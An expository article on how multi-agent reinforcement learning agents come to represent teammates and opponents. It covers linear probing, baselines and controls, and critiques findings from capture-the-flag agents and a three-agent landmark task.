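# Representations of other agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning systems

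## What it means to represent another agent, and how it is tested

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At every time step, the agent receives an observation of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward that depends on the outcome. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the environment also contains other agents, which may be teammates, opponents or both. The ego agent is the one whose internal activity is being examined, and all the others are co-players.

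*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formal model, the partially observable stochastic game. The game has a set of states and a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the players' actions. Each player has its own reward function and receives its own observations instead of seeing the state itself. The ego agent's task is to find the policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is its own reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. This expected value depends on the co-players' policies, but the sum includes no reward for predicting what they do.

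How much a player can see varies from game to game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018), the capture-the-flag agents receive a first-person image of 84 by 84 pixels, which does not show an opponent behind a wall. An agent with such a limited view needs memory, usually provided by a recurrent network. This network carries a vector of internal activations, the hidden state, from one step to the next: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where oₜ is the observation at step t. A memoryless network also has a hidden state in the sense of internal activations, but computes it from the current observation alone.

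An agent also needs other players to train with. In self-play, these are current or past copies of itself. Jaderberg and colleagues instead trained a population of 30 agents in parallel and drew the four players of each two-against-two match from it, favouring players of similar skill. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to make soup in the cooperative game Overcooked alongside a range of partners whose policies were frozen. The choice of partners affects what the agent has to learn. An agent that always meets the same partner can encode that partner's habits in its weights during training, but if the partner changes from game to game, the agent can only adapt by working out during play which partner it has.

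### Does it, and must it?

The designers of such agents usually reward only results, such as a captured flag, a delivered soup, or a won game. The agent's hidden state may still come to contain information about teammates and opponents, because that information helps it get those results. Experiments can test whether a particular agent has this information, but no number of successful experiments can show that every agent that plays well with others must have it.

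In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about an agent alone in its environment. The agent can pursue a wide range of goals, including some that take several steps in sequence, and its success rate never falls below a fixed fraction of the best possible. The theorem states that such an agent's policy determines the transition probabilities of its environment to within a bounded error, so anyone who could query the policy with enough different goals could reconstruct a model of the environment from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent observes the environment fully and that the environment's rules do not change, and the conclusion fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. A game with co-players meets the assumption of unchanging rules only as long as the co-players' policies do not change.

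### What there is to encode

To "represent another agent" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. The simplest is to represent a co-player's location. The ego agent can perceive this while the co-player is in view, but has to remember or estimate it once the co-player disappears behind a wall. Jaderberg and colleagues looked for several facts in their agents, including the answer to "Did I see my teammate recently?"

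*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) studied three agents that had to spread out over three landmarks, and defined a co-player's intention as the landmark it covered at the last step of the episode. This is a modest definition, because a co-player already close to a landmark will often end up there, and an ego agent could predict that from distances without any notion of a goal.

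What a co-player can see depends on where it stands, which way it faces and what blocks its view. These limits matter in any game of pursuit or hiding, and they can lead to false beliefs. For example, an agent that was looking the other way when an object moved will go to the object's old place. Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with the "Sally-Anne" task, in which one character moves a toy while another is out of the room.

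Finally, an agent can represent its co-player's type, a lasting property that is not directly visible. In the Overcooked experiments of Mon-Williams and colleagues, the type consists of two waiting times between actions, one for when the partner prepares ingredients and one for when it serves soup. The ego agent cannot read these times from a single snapshot of the kitchen and can only infer them from the partner's behavior over time.

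### Models that somebody asked for

Some researchers use explicit agent modelling, in which they give a system a module or training objective specifically for predicting other agents, rather than waiting for such knowledge to appear on its own. The best-known example is ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) presented in *Machine Theory of Mind*. It is named after "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

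The ToMnet observes agents moving about in small grid worlds and has three parts. A character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors up to summarise what the agent is generally like. A mental state net uses this summary and the current episode so far to produce a second vector, which represents the agent's present state of mind. A prediction net takes both vectors and the current situation and outputs forecasts, including probabilities for the agent's next action. The ToMnet is trained by predicting the behaviour of many unfamiliar agents and checking each prediction against what the agent actually does.

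In the simplest experiment, the watched agents had no goals, and each picked its moves from its own fixed set of probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the observer, ToMnet, on 1,000 such agents, with between zero and ten past observations of each, and its predictions came to approximate those of ideal Bayesian inference. Later experiments used agents that were trained by reinforcement learning and saw only part of their surroundings, and ToMnet's predictions accounted for these agents' false beliefs. ToMnet itself never plays. It sees the whole grid and every action, and its training signal is the accuracy of its predictions. The experiments show that a network can learn to model other agents when it is trained to predict them, but they leave open whether a player trained to win would also learn to do so.

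Other explicit methods are part of the playing agent itself. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) have the agent apply its own policy to the other agent's situation. It works out which hidden goal would make its own policy act as the other just did, and updates its estimate of the other's goal accordingly. A more recent system by Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trains four recurrent encoders, which separately predict the opponents' next actions, the opponents' current observations, future states of the game and the ego agent's own future rewards. A further module learns how to weight the four for the policy. The system has four encoders because the most useful information differs between games. In rock-paper-scissors it is the opponent's next move, whereas in chess the position several moves ahead matters more.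 An agent trained on results alone faces the same variation, so there is no reason to expect its hidden state to hold the same kind of information in every game.

At the other end, agents encode their partners without being trained to do so. The Overcooked agent of Mon-Williams and colleagues has a general-purpose recurrent network and a reward for soup, but no component or objective that concerns partners. Some agents are harder to classify. Jaderberg and colleagues trained theirs with two auxiliary objectives, controlling pixels and predicting reward. Neither is specifically about co-players, but teammates caused some of the game events that generated the reward.

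### Fitting a probe

To look for information that an agent was not trained to represent, researchers usually fit a probe, a small classifier or regression, after training ends, leaving the agent's network unchanged. They let the trained agent play many games and record, at every step, its hidden state h and the true answer z to some question about the game, which the game engine supplies. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, w·h + b. For a yes-or-no question, logistic regression adjusts w and b until high sums go with "yes" and low sums with "no". Jaderberg and colleagues did this on 4.5 million game situations for 40 questions, each at five time offsets from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, for a total of 200 facts.

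The probe should be simple because a large network could compute the answer itself from raw information in the agent's activations, so its success would be weak evidence that the agent represents the answer. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so anything it decodes was already encoded there in a fairly simple form.

A probe with hundreds of weights can also fit chance patterns in its data, so only its score on held-out data counts. Neighbouring steps of the same game are nearly identical, and if individual steps are split at random between the fitting set and the test set, almost every test case has a near-duplicate in the fitting set. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore kept whole episodes together and repeated the fit three times, so that each third of the episodes served once as the test set. At 4,500 steps a game, their 4.5 million situations amount to only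 about a thousand games of one player's experience.

Mon-Williams and colleagues ran 20 episodes with each combination of partner speeds, using 16 to fit the probe and 4 to test it. Here too, no episode is used for both. But every combination of speeds appears in both the fitting and test data, so the score does not measure how well the probe would work on a partner outside those combinations.

For yes-or-no facts, the most useful score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random moment when the fact held than to a random moment when it did not, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It does not depend on how rare the fact is, because it always compares one positive case with one negative case.

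### What a score has to beat

A probe's score has to be compared with the score possible without reading the agent's hidden state. The simplest baseline is a constant guess. In one training run of Matiisen and colleagues, one of the three agents covered landmark 3 in 99% of the team's successful episodes. A probe for that agent's destination can predict "landmark 3" every time and look nearly perfect, whatever the hidden state contains. The researchers noticed this and shuffled the agents' roles during training so that no agent consistently went to the same landmark, which lowered the chance level to about 33%.

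When the fact is a quantity, the constant guess is its average, and the probe is scored by R², the share of the variation it accounts for. An R² of zero means the probe does no better than guessing the average. *SkyNet* (2026) reports such a test on an agent for a card game with face-down cards. The probes estimated the sum of the opponent's hidden cards at 44,179 decisions from 150 games. The probe on the baseline agent scored no higher than zero, while the probe on a variant with extra outputs trained to estimate hidden information reached 0.168. Such tests can therefore find nothing, and even training aimed at hidden information may leave only faint traces that a linear probe can read.

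Shuffling the labels checks the probe itself. The experimenter randomly reassigns the true answers, which breaks any link between the answers and the hidden states, and then fits the probe again. Any score that remains comes from how often each answer occurs or from a fault in the procedure. Mon-Williams and colleagues used a similar control in which they kept the true answers and replaced the hidden states with random numbers.

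A stricter test compares a probe on the hidden state with one on the raw observation. In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) trained an agent for two-player Indian rummy, in which each player tries to arrange 13 cards into sequences and sets without seeing the other's hand. Mohan concludes from linear probes that the network implicitly models the opponent's hidden hand. However, the network's input already marks the agent's own cards, the opponent's discards and the cards the opponent has taken from the open pile. The opponent cannot hold any of the agent's cards and must hold any card taken from the open pile and not since discarded. A probe on this input should therefore also beat chance, and only accuracy beyond that probe's would be evidence that the network models the opponent.

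Even such a surplus would need careful interpretation. The rummy agent's reward does not involve the opponent's hand, but it was first trained to imitate 10,000 games by a search-based player that tracks the opponent's draws and discards. Some of what the probe detects may have come from copying that player.

The last comparison is with an untrained network of the same design, with random weights. Random weights still mix the inputs in nonlinear ways, and a random recurrent network retains some information about recent inputs, so a probe may do better on its activations than on the current observation. Jaderberg and colleagues fitted their probes to a randomly initialised copy of their agent as well as to the trained agents.

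*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of Othello games. Probes can recover the board position from its activations, but the same probes fail on a randomly initialised copy, which serves as a control. How much probes can recover from an untrained network probably depends on the network's design and on the game, so experimenters still need to run this control on other systems.

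### What a network can add to its observation

Information theory limits what a probe could find in the first place. The mutual information between two variables, I(x; z) = H(z) − H(z | x), measures in bits how far knowledge of x reduces the uncertainty H about z. Let z be a fact about a co-player, o the ego agent's observation, and h the activations that a memoryless network computes from o. One can write the information that o and h jointly carry about z in two ways:

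I(o, h; z) = I(o; z) + I(h; z | o) = I(h; z) + I(o; z | h)

The term I(h; z | o) is zero because the network computes h from o and nothing else that bears on z, and I(o; z | h) cannot be negative. Therefore I(h; z) ≤ I(o; z), which is the data-processing inequality. This means a memoryless network cannot contain any information about a co-player that its observation lacks.

A hidden layer can make information easier to read. Suppose that a co-player is to the left or the right of a doorway, that it is moving left or right, and that all four combinations are equally common. The co-player is approaching the doorway when it is on the left and moving right, or on the right and moving left. Its position and direction together therefore carry one full bit about whether it is approaching. A linear probe on these two raw inputs has an AUC of exactly 50%, because approaching cases are as likely to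 score below the other cases as above them, whatever weights the probe uses. If a hidden layer has one unit for each combination, a linear probe on that layer reaches 100%, even though the layer adds no information.

Matiisen and colleagues studied memoryless agents. They found that the co-players' destinations were easier to decode from the agents' first hidden layer than from the observation, although, in their interpretation, the observation already contained everything relevant.

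A similar pattern appears in language models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares probes on a language model's hidden states with a linear baseline that uses only the bare facts of the game, such as the payoffs and the round number. The baseline predicts the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe does, since the frequency of past actions is a simple function of the history. But it does no better than chance at predicting the opponent's type, which the probe predicts well.

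Memory changes the bound because the hidden state of a recurrent network depends on the whole series of observations. The inequality becomes I(hₜ; z) ≤ I(o₁, …, oₜ; z), and the right-hand side cannot shrink as the game goes on. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be fast, in which case it moves at every step, or slow, in which case it moves at every fourth step. A single frame shows its position but carries no information about its type. If the partner has not moved by the second frame, it must be slow, and if it has moved, it is fast with a probability of 80%. On average, the second frame provides about 0.55 bits of information about the type. The third frame settles the type, bringing the total to one bit, since a slow partner cannot move twice in a row. A memoryless network that receives one frame at a time has no information about the type at any step. A recurrent network can reach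 the full bit, but it may not retain the earlier observations it needs to do so.

Experiments show agents building up information about each other during an episode. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), recurrent agents work in pairs. Each agent has one of three private states, and the two exchange messages. A probe for the other agent's state is right 33.4% of the time at the start, which is chance, and 99.9% of the time after two rounds of messages. These agents were in effect telling each other the answer, whereas inference from a co-player's movements is likely to be slower and less complete. In either case, a probe score that starts at chance and climbs during the episode suggests that the agent gathered the information from its co-player.

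### Single units and rare facts

Some findings concern a single neuron instead of the whole hidden state. A selective unit is a neuron whose activation alone is enough to tell whether a fact holds. To find such units, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games and fitted a decision tree with a single split, which selects the neuron and threshold that best predict the fact. They called the neuron "distinctly selective" if the prediction was correct on more than 97% of the 450,000 recorded steps.

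Whether 97% accuracy is impressive depends on how often the fact holds. If a fact holds on 3% of steps (13,500 of 450,000), always answering "no", regardless of the neuron, is right 97% of the time. For any rarer fact, always answering "no" exceeds the threshold, so a neuron unrelated to the fact could be labeled "selective".

Plain accuracy can also make a good neuron look little better than always answering "no". Suppose a fact holds on 3% of steps, and a neuron fires on 90% of those steps and on 2% of the others. Its accuracy is 97.8%, against 97% for always answering "no", while its AUC is 94%, against 50%. Still, about four in ten of its firings are false alarms (8,730 out of 20,880), because the fact holds on so few steps. To show that a neuron fires if and only if a teammate has the flag, a paper would need to report the misses, the false alarms and the base rate. The probes on the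 full hidden state avoid the problem with plain accuracy, because Jaderberg and colleagues scored them by AUC and fitted them with balanced logistic regression, which gives the rare answer as much total weight as the common one.

### Decodable, more explicit, used

Reports that an agent "models" its co-players tend to conflate three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The weakest is that information about a co-player is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it on held-out games better than a stated baseline. This may be true even of a network that only passes its input along.

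The next claim is that the information is more explicit in the hidden state than in the input. To support it, an experimenter has to show that the same kind of probe scores lower on the input, and also lower on the hidden state of a network with random weights. For a recurrent agent, the input probe should be given the history of observations, because a probe on the hidden state may outperform one on the current frame only because the hidden state retains information from earlier frames.

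The strongest claim is that the agent uses the information, meaning that it would act differently if the information were different. A probe score cannot establish this, because the experimenter chose the probe's weights and the agent's policy need not compute the same sum. A probe could even succeed on an untrained recurrent network, whose hidden state may hold traces of what the opponent has just done, although no training has made the network's actions depend on the opponent. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* likewise distinguishes what probes support from what interventions support. An intervention is a deliberate change to the agent's activations, inputs or co-players to see whether its behaviour changes.

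## Game situation and single units in capture-the-flag agents

Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind presented the capture-the-flag agents in a 2018 preprint and then in *Science* in 2019. They describe a neuron that fired "if and only if" the teammate had the flag, although nobody had trained the agent to report its teammate's actions. How to interpret such a neuron depends on what the agent could see on its screen and which events earned it reward.

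### The game and the agent

Two teams, of two players each during training, compete for five minutes to capture each other's flags. To score, a player picks up the flag at the opposing base by touching it, carries it home and touches its own team's flag, which must be at the base at that moment. Players can also tag opponents from a distance. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and respawns, meaning it returns to its own base after a delay. The dropped flag is then "stray". An attacker can pick up a stray flag, and a player from the team that owns it can return it to base by touching it.

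A player causes every change in a flag's status. An agent that encodes "our flag is away from the base" therefore also encodes, in a weak sense, that an opponent has been there.

The games take place on randomly generated maps, either indoor mazes or hilly outdoor landscapes. The agent receives 15 images a second and responds to each with one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Like a human player's screen, each image shows the player's team, shield and flag status.

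Jaderberg and colleagues named their agent FTW, for "For The Win". A convolutional network condenses each image into a vector and passes it to the faster of two recurrent networks, which updates its hidden state at every step using that vector and the agent's last action and reward. The slower network updates once every τ steps, where τ is between 5 and 20, or roughly a third of a second to 1.3 seconds. Both recurrent networks can also write to an external memory and read from it later.

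The slow network outputs a probability distribution P over a vector z, which serves as a forecast for the steps until its next update. The fast network takes the new images into account and outputs a revised distribution Q. The agent draws z from Q and acts on it. Leaving aside some additional objectives, training maximises

E_Q[R] − D_KL(Q‖P)

where R is the discounted reward and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P. The agent therefore pays a price whenever its moment-to-moment state departs from the slow forecast. This probably favours information that stays valid for many steps, such as who is carrying a flag.

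The result of a match is a single signal after 4,500 steps, and an agent that Jaderberg and colleagues trained on this signal alone learned nothing. They therefore let the agents earn reward for 13 kinds of game event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each FTW agent has its own table of what these events are worth, and population training adjusts the table. It periodically compares two of the 30 agents. If one is clearly weaker, it receives a copy of the other's network, reward table and training settings, with occasional random changes of 20% up or down, so reward tables that lead to wins spread through the population. Training lasted about 450,000 games.

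In a tournament with 40 people experienced in such games, teams of two fully trained FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's account of the published study, shows that the agents overtook strong human players after about 180,000 training games. Fast reactions explain only part of this advantage. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against agents trained with a visual delay of 267 milliseconds, which is comparable to human reaction times.

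### Forty questions at five moments

To find out what the agents encoded, Jaderberg and colleagues fitted the linear probes described earlier to the combined hidden state of the two recurrent networks, with one probe for each of 40 questions at each of five time offsets. They probed FTW agents from several stages of training, the untrained copy and a baseline agent trained by self-play. The probes did not read the external memory, so they could have missed facts that an agent had stored there but not yet retrieved.

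For the fact "both flags are stray", the probe on the FTW agent reached an AUC of 91%, against 70% for the self-play agent. This is the only fact for which Jaderberg and colleagues give exact scores in the text, and they present the others in a chart. More generally, they found that the FTW agent's hidden state encoded facts about the past particularly well.

The 21-point gap might not come from the varied teammates and opponents that the FTW agent met in population training, because the self-play agent differed in other ways too. It had a single recurrent network instead of two at different speeds, and its reward table was fixed. It was also a weaker player, so its games probably contained a different mix of situations. Jaderberg and colleagues trained two intermediate agents, one that combined population training with fixed rewards and another that added adjustable rewards but kept the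 single recurrent network. They compared the playing strength of these agents but left them out of the chart of probe scores. Probing them would help to show which difference produced the gap.

The 200 facts extend at most 20 frames into the past or future, which is a shorter time than their wording suggests. One of them is "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", and Jaderberg and colleagues describe the set as covering the distant and recent past, the present and the future. They do not define a frame. Twenty frames last 1.3 seconds if a frame is one of the agent's own steps, which occur 15 times a second, or a third of a second if it is one of the game's 60 frames a second.

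Over such short spans, a probe can do well on questions about the future without any forecasting. Suppose that a flag keeps the same status for ten seconds on average and changes at random. At any moment, there is about a one-in-eight chance that its status will change within 1.3 seconds, so a probe that gives the present status as its forecast will be right about 87% of the time. High scores at the future offsets would therefore be weak evidence that an agent anticipates what others will do, at least for facts that change slowly.

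The order in which facts became decodable from the agent's hidden state gives some idea of what drives the encoding. Facts about the agent's own base came first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and about picking up the flag. Immediately useful facts about flags came before facts about tagging or the teammate's situation. Early in training, the agents' reward tables put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag, so the facts that bore most directly on reward came first.

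The agent may be late to represent whether its teammate holds a flag simply because agents play badly at the start of training. A teammate that rarely holds a flag gives the agent few chances to learn to recognize when it does. The order in which the representations appear fits both this explanation and the previous one.

### From many neurons to one

A probe on the whole hidden state can succeed whether its weighted sum draws a little from each of hundreds of neurons or almost entirely from one. To look for single neurons that carry the information, Jaderberg and colleagues applied the one-split decision tree described earlier to games against Bot 3, a scripted, medium-skill opponent that comes with Quake.

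The fitting procedure tries combinations of a neuron and an activation threshold, each of which divides the 450,000 recorded steps into a high-activation group and a low-activation group. If the fact holds on a proportion p of the steps in a group, the group's Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is zero when all the steps agree and reaches its maximum of one half when they are evenly mixed. The procedure keeps the combination with the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size, and the tree then predicts the majority answer in each group. The 97% cutoff for a "distinctly selective" neuron applies to these predictions.

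The FTW agent had four such neurons. In the preprint and in their later account, Jaderberg and colleagues mention one that indicates whether an opponent has taken the agent's flag, one that indicates whether the teammate is holding the opponents' flag and one that indicates whether the agent itself is respawning. The self-play agent had two. This comparison involves one agent of each kind, and the count includes neurons unrelated to co-players, such as the one for respawning.

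The single neurons appeared late in training. After 45,000 games, the information was already present but spread over many neurons. By around 200,000 games, one highly discriminative neuron carried it. The self-play agent showed less of this change. Jaderberg and colleagues compare these neurons to "concept cells", neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person or thing however it is presented.

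The test does not fully support the comparison. An accuracy of 97% allows nine seconds of errors in a five-minute game, so it cannot establish that a neuron is active "if and only if" a fact holds. Jaderberg and colleagues also mention no correction for base rates. Without one, a tree that always outputs "no" would pass for any fact that holds for less than nine seconds per game.

How much this matters depends on the neuron. Teams of two FTW agents beat the human teams by an average of 16 flags per game, so they must have captured at least 16 per game on average. If the teammate carried half of these home, it made eight trips, and "my teammate is holding the flag" would be true for more than nine seconds in total as long as each trip took more than about a second. Crossing a maze from one base to the other surely takes longer than that. If the games against Bot 3 were similar, always answering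 "no" would fail the test, so the neuron's score is informative.

The neuron for the agent's own flag may reach a high accuracy more easily, because FTW agents won nearly all their games against Bot 3 and these opponents may seldom have held the flag for long. Jaderberg and colleagues' plots of how its activations are distributed in each situation are therefore better evidence than its accuracy. If the two distributions barely overlap, the neuron separates the situations however rare one of them is.

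### What the agent could read off its screen

Even a perfectly selective neuron may only encode what is visible on the agent's screen. The screen shows flag status throughout the game, so an agent alone in a corridor can see from a corner of the image that a flag is gone. If the display also distinguishes a carried flag from a dropped one, the agent can answer "are both flags stray?" almost directly from the screen. It still has to learn to recognise a small symbol in an 84 by 84 pixel image, but this perceptual task requires no inference about unseen players.

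A similar doubt applies to the study's best-known type of figure, a map of the agent's hidden states. Jaderberg and colleagues made it with t-SNE, which places long vectors on a plane so that similar ones end up close together. They coloured each point by game situation, a combination of flag status, room type and whether the agent was respawning. Points of the same colour formed clusters, which means that the agent's network responded similarly to situations that a human player would group together.

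But agents in the same game situation also saw similar images. In the indoor mazes, the red team's base is painted red, the blue team's base blue, the other rooms grey and the corridors yellow. A network that reacted mostly to the dominant colour in the image would therefore also produce hidden states that cluster by type of room. The images also differ by flag status, which is displayed on screen. A t-SNE map of the raw images would have shown how much of the clustering was present before the recurrent networks processed them.

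Saliency maps give some evidence about what the neurons respond to. For a neuron with activation f and a pixel x, the saliency is the size of the derivative ∂f/∂x, summed over the pixel's three colour values. It is large where a slight change in the image would change the neuron's activation. Jaderberg and colleagues show such maps, spanning about a quarter of a second, for a neuron that encodes whether an opponent is holding a flag. At first, the neuron is most sensitive to the part of the image showing the opponent with the flag. Two steps later, it is sensitive to both opponents. After another two steps, when somebody has tagged the carrier and the flag is back at its base, it is most sensitive to the on-screen information.

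The saliency result confirms that the neuron draws on the display, but it counts against the view that the neuron only copies it, since the activation also depended on the sight of the carrier. The result comes from a single situation, chosen for illustration, in which an opponent happened to be in view. When the carrier is behind a wall, the display may be the only evidence of the flag's status in the current image. Saliency also omits whatever the neuron retains from earlier images, because the derivative concerns only the current one. A more direct experiment would cover the display during play and check whether the neuron still follows the flag, but Jaderberg and colleagues do not report one.

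### What the agent earned reward for

Six of the 13 events in the reward table are flag actions by other players, which gives the agents another reason to encode these actions. The self-play agent used Quake's default points for these events, whereas each FTW agent started with a positive or negative value for each, which population training then adjusted.

| Event | Reward for the self-play agent | Initial reward for an FTW agent |
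|---|---|---|
| Teammate captured the flag | 5 | positive |
| Teammate picked up the flag | 0 | positive |
| Teammate returned the flag | 0 | positive |
| Opponents captured the flag | 0 | negative |
| Opponents picked up the flag | 0 | negative |
| Opponents returned the flag | 0 | negative |

These values affect what the network learns, partly because the agent improves its policy by also learning a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward five seconds (75 steps) away counts for 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47%, of its full value. If the agent earns reward when its teammate captures a flag, its estimate will be more accurate if its hidden state registers that the teammate is on the way home with one. Similarly, because the agent is penalized when an opponent captures its flag, registering that an opponent is carrying the flag away makes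 the estimate more accurate. Population training roughly doubled this penalty.

The auxiliary objective of reward prediction has a similar effect. It trains the network to predict reward from sequences of three observations, and half of the sequences in each training batch come from moments with a non-zero reward. For an FTW agent, these include moments when another player does something with a flag, such as a teammate's pick-up or an opponent's capture. The self-play agent has the same objective, but five of the six events are worth nothing to it, so those two events give it no reward to predict.

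Agents can also get information about game events without the image, because the fast network receives the previous step's reward as an input. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the agents had no direct access to the events, but once the entries in an agent's reward table differ from one another, the size of a reward is enough to identify the event that has just occurred. A recurrent neuron could switch on when the reward for "teammate picked up the flag" arrives and switch off at the reward for "teammate captured the flag" or "opponents returned the flag". It would then track the teammate's possession of the flag without visual input. It would be wrong mainly after an opponent tags the teammate and the flag lies on the ground, because no event in the table marks that moment.

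Jaderberg and colleagues do not examine whether their neuron works like this, and the saliency maps suggest that at least one of the neurons also uses the image. But the self-play agent could not have learned to do this, since it got no reward when its teammate picked up a flag. This alone might explain part of the difference in probe scores and the smaller number of selective neurons.

No training label named any of the 200 facts, and Jaderberg and colleagues describe their result as "the spontaneous emergence of these concepts purely through RL-based training". But what other players did with the flags appeared on the agents' screens and changed their rewards, and the training procedure made the agents predict those rewards. It is therefore unsurprising that agents that play this well encoded what other players did with the flags. It would be more surprising if they encoded a fact with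 no symbol on the screen and no entry in the reward table, such as where the teammate is when it is out of sight.

### Following a teammate

If the neuron for the teammate's flag affects play, its effect might appear in how the agents treat a teammate who has the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues analysed behaviour by cutting games into two-second segments and describing each step of a segment with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether the teammate was visible and whether a given player was nearby. A neural network compressed each segment into 128 numbers, and a clustering method grouped the results into 32 types of behaviour. Some of these are familiar from human play, such as defending the home base, waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, and following a teammate.

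Midway through training, agents often followed a teammate who had the flag, but they later mostly stopped. Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) suggest that they stopped as they learned to divide the work in a more complementary way. The single neuron that responds to a teammate having the flag appeared at around 200,000 games, near the middle of training, and was still present in the finished agent. If it affects the finished agent's play, it probably does so through behavior other than following.

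The agents may use the single neuron's information when they wait in the opponents' base. When the teammate brings a flag home, the flag reappears in that base, where a waiting player can take it at once, so it helps to know that the teammate is on its way. But the agents learned to wait there early in training, long before the single neuron appeared. At that stage they must have relied on the information in its distributed form, on the display, or on a habit that didn't depend on the teammate.

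The human players in the tournament rated the FTW agents as more collaborative than other humans. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* cautioned that the agents "aren't really collaborating" as humans do. The ratings measure how collaborative the agents seemed to their partners. A player that defends the base reliably and grabs every free flag could earn a high rating without paying much attention to other players.

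### Opponents who learned the agents' routes

Jaderberg and colleagues also invited two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in the agents. The testers played as a team against two FTW agents whose networks were fixed, and they could talk to each other. The first test used a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours of practice, the testers could beat the agents consistently. They played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, drew maps, and then coordinated their flag runs to avoid the agents.

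In a second test, the map changed with every game, and the testers found no strategy that worked reliably. Even after twelve hours of practice, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%.

Over many games, the testers had built a model of a lasting habit in the agents' play, which stopped being useful once the map kept changing. The agents could not learn about the testers in the same way, because their weights were fixed. They could store information about the testers only in their hidden state and external memory, which presumably started empty in each five-minute game. Within a game, they had some evidence that their opponents were avoiding them, since they kept travelling the same corridors and meeting nobody while their flag disappeared, but they did not change their play enough to stop it. Perhaps their hidden state never encoded the pattern, or perhaps it did but this didn't affect the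 routes they chose. A probe for the opponents' routes, fitted to recordings of those games, could have distinguished the two cases.

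## Predicting where teammates and opponents will go

The probes on the capture-the-flag agents predicted at most 1.3 seconds ahead, and most facts about other players stay the same over such a short span. Two other research groups tried to decode longer forecasts. One predicted where each of three simple agents would be at the end of an episode. The other searched OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, for signs of events up to 90 seconds in the future.

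### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen and colleagues placed three agents and three landmarks on a plane, in episodes of 25 steps. The reward at each step is

r = −(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) − c

where dᵢ is the distance from landmark i to the nearest agent and c is the number of collisions. (The paper prints the formula without the first minus sign, but agents with that reward would learn to stay away from the landmarks.) The reward is highest when each agent covers a different landmark, and it does not matter which agent takes which.

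Each agent's observation consists of 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the positions of the landmarks and the other two agents relative to itself. The observation does not include the other agents' velocities, and the agent has no memory, so it cannot determine which way the others are moving.

The researchers trained the agents for 100,000 episodes with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), in which an auxiliary network receives all the agents' observations and actions during training but is not used afterwards. They then recorded 4,000 more episodes and fitted a linear readout to each agent's first hidden layer, which has 128 units, to predict which of the three landmarks a given agent would cover at the last step. They fitted a separate readout for each of the 25 steps, using three quarters of the episodes, and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they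 did the same with the raw observation, the second hidden layer and the agent's actions.

This test would have revealed little about ordinarily trained agents, because each tended to go to particular landmarks. Such habits can form because every observation lists the other agents in a fixed order, so each network can learn what the agent in each position usually does. Matiisen and colleagues shuffled the order at the start of every training episode to remove this regularity.

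In agents trained with shuffling, readouts from the first hidden layer predicted the other agents' final landmarks with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for chance. Readouts from the raw observation and the second hidden layer were less accurate. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer is more involved in choosing the agent's own action and loses some of the information about others.

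Readouts from the actions did no better than chance, but this does not mean the agents ignored each other. An action is a push in some direction, and the landmarks are in different places in each episode, so a push to the left does not reveal which landmark the agent itself is heading for, let alone where its co-players are going.

### Intention or distance

The readouts from the first hidden layer predicted co-players' final landmarks better than chance from the first step, before anyone had moved. There was no behaviour yet from which to infer an intention, so the prediction must have come from the layout. Accuracy rose during the episode, as expected, because co-players get closer to their final landmarks, and by the last step the readout only requires their current positions.

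Distances could also explain why the first hidden layer did better than the observation. Let a be a co-player's position and l₁ and l₂ the positions of two landmarks. The co-player is closer to landmark 1 if

|a − l₁|² − |a − l₂|² = |l₁|² − |l₂|² − 2a·(l₁ − l₂) < 0

The expression in the middle contains squares and products of coordinates, but a linear readout on the observation can only add up the coordinates themselves. The hidden layer applies a nonlinear function to 128 different sums of coordinates, and a linear readout can combine the results to approximate the comparison. An agent needs such comparisons to choose its own landmark, so the hidden layer's advantage may show only that the network compares distances. Matiisen and colleagues do not report the control with an untrained network, which might have had a similar advantage.

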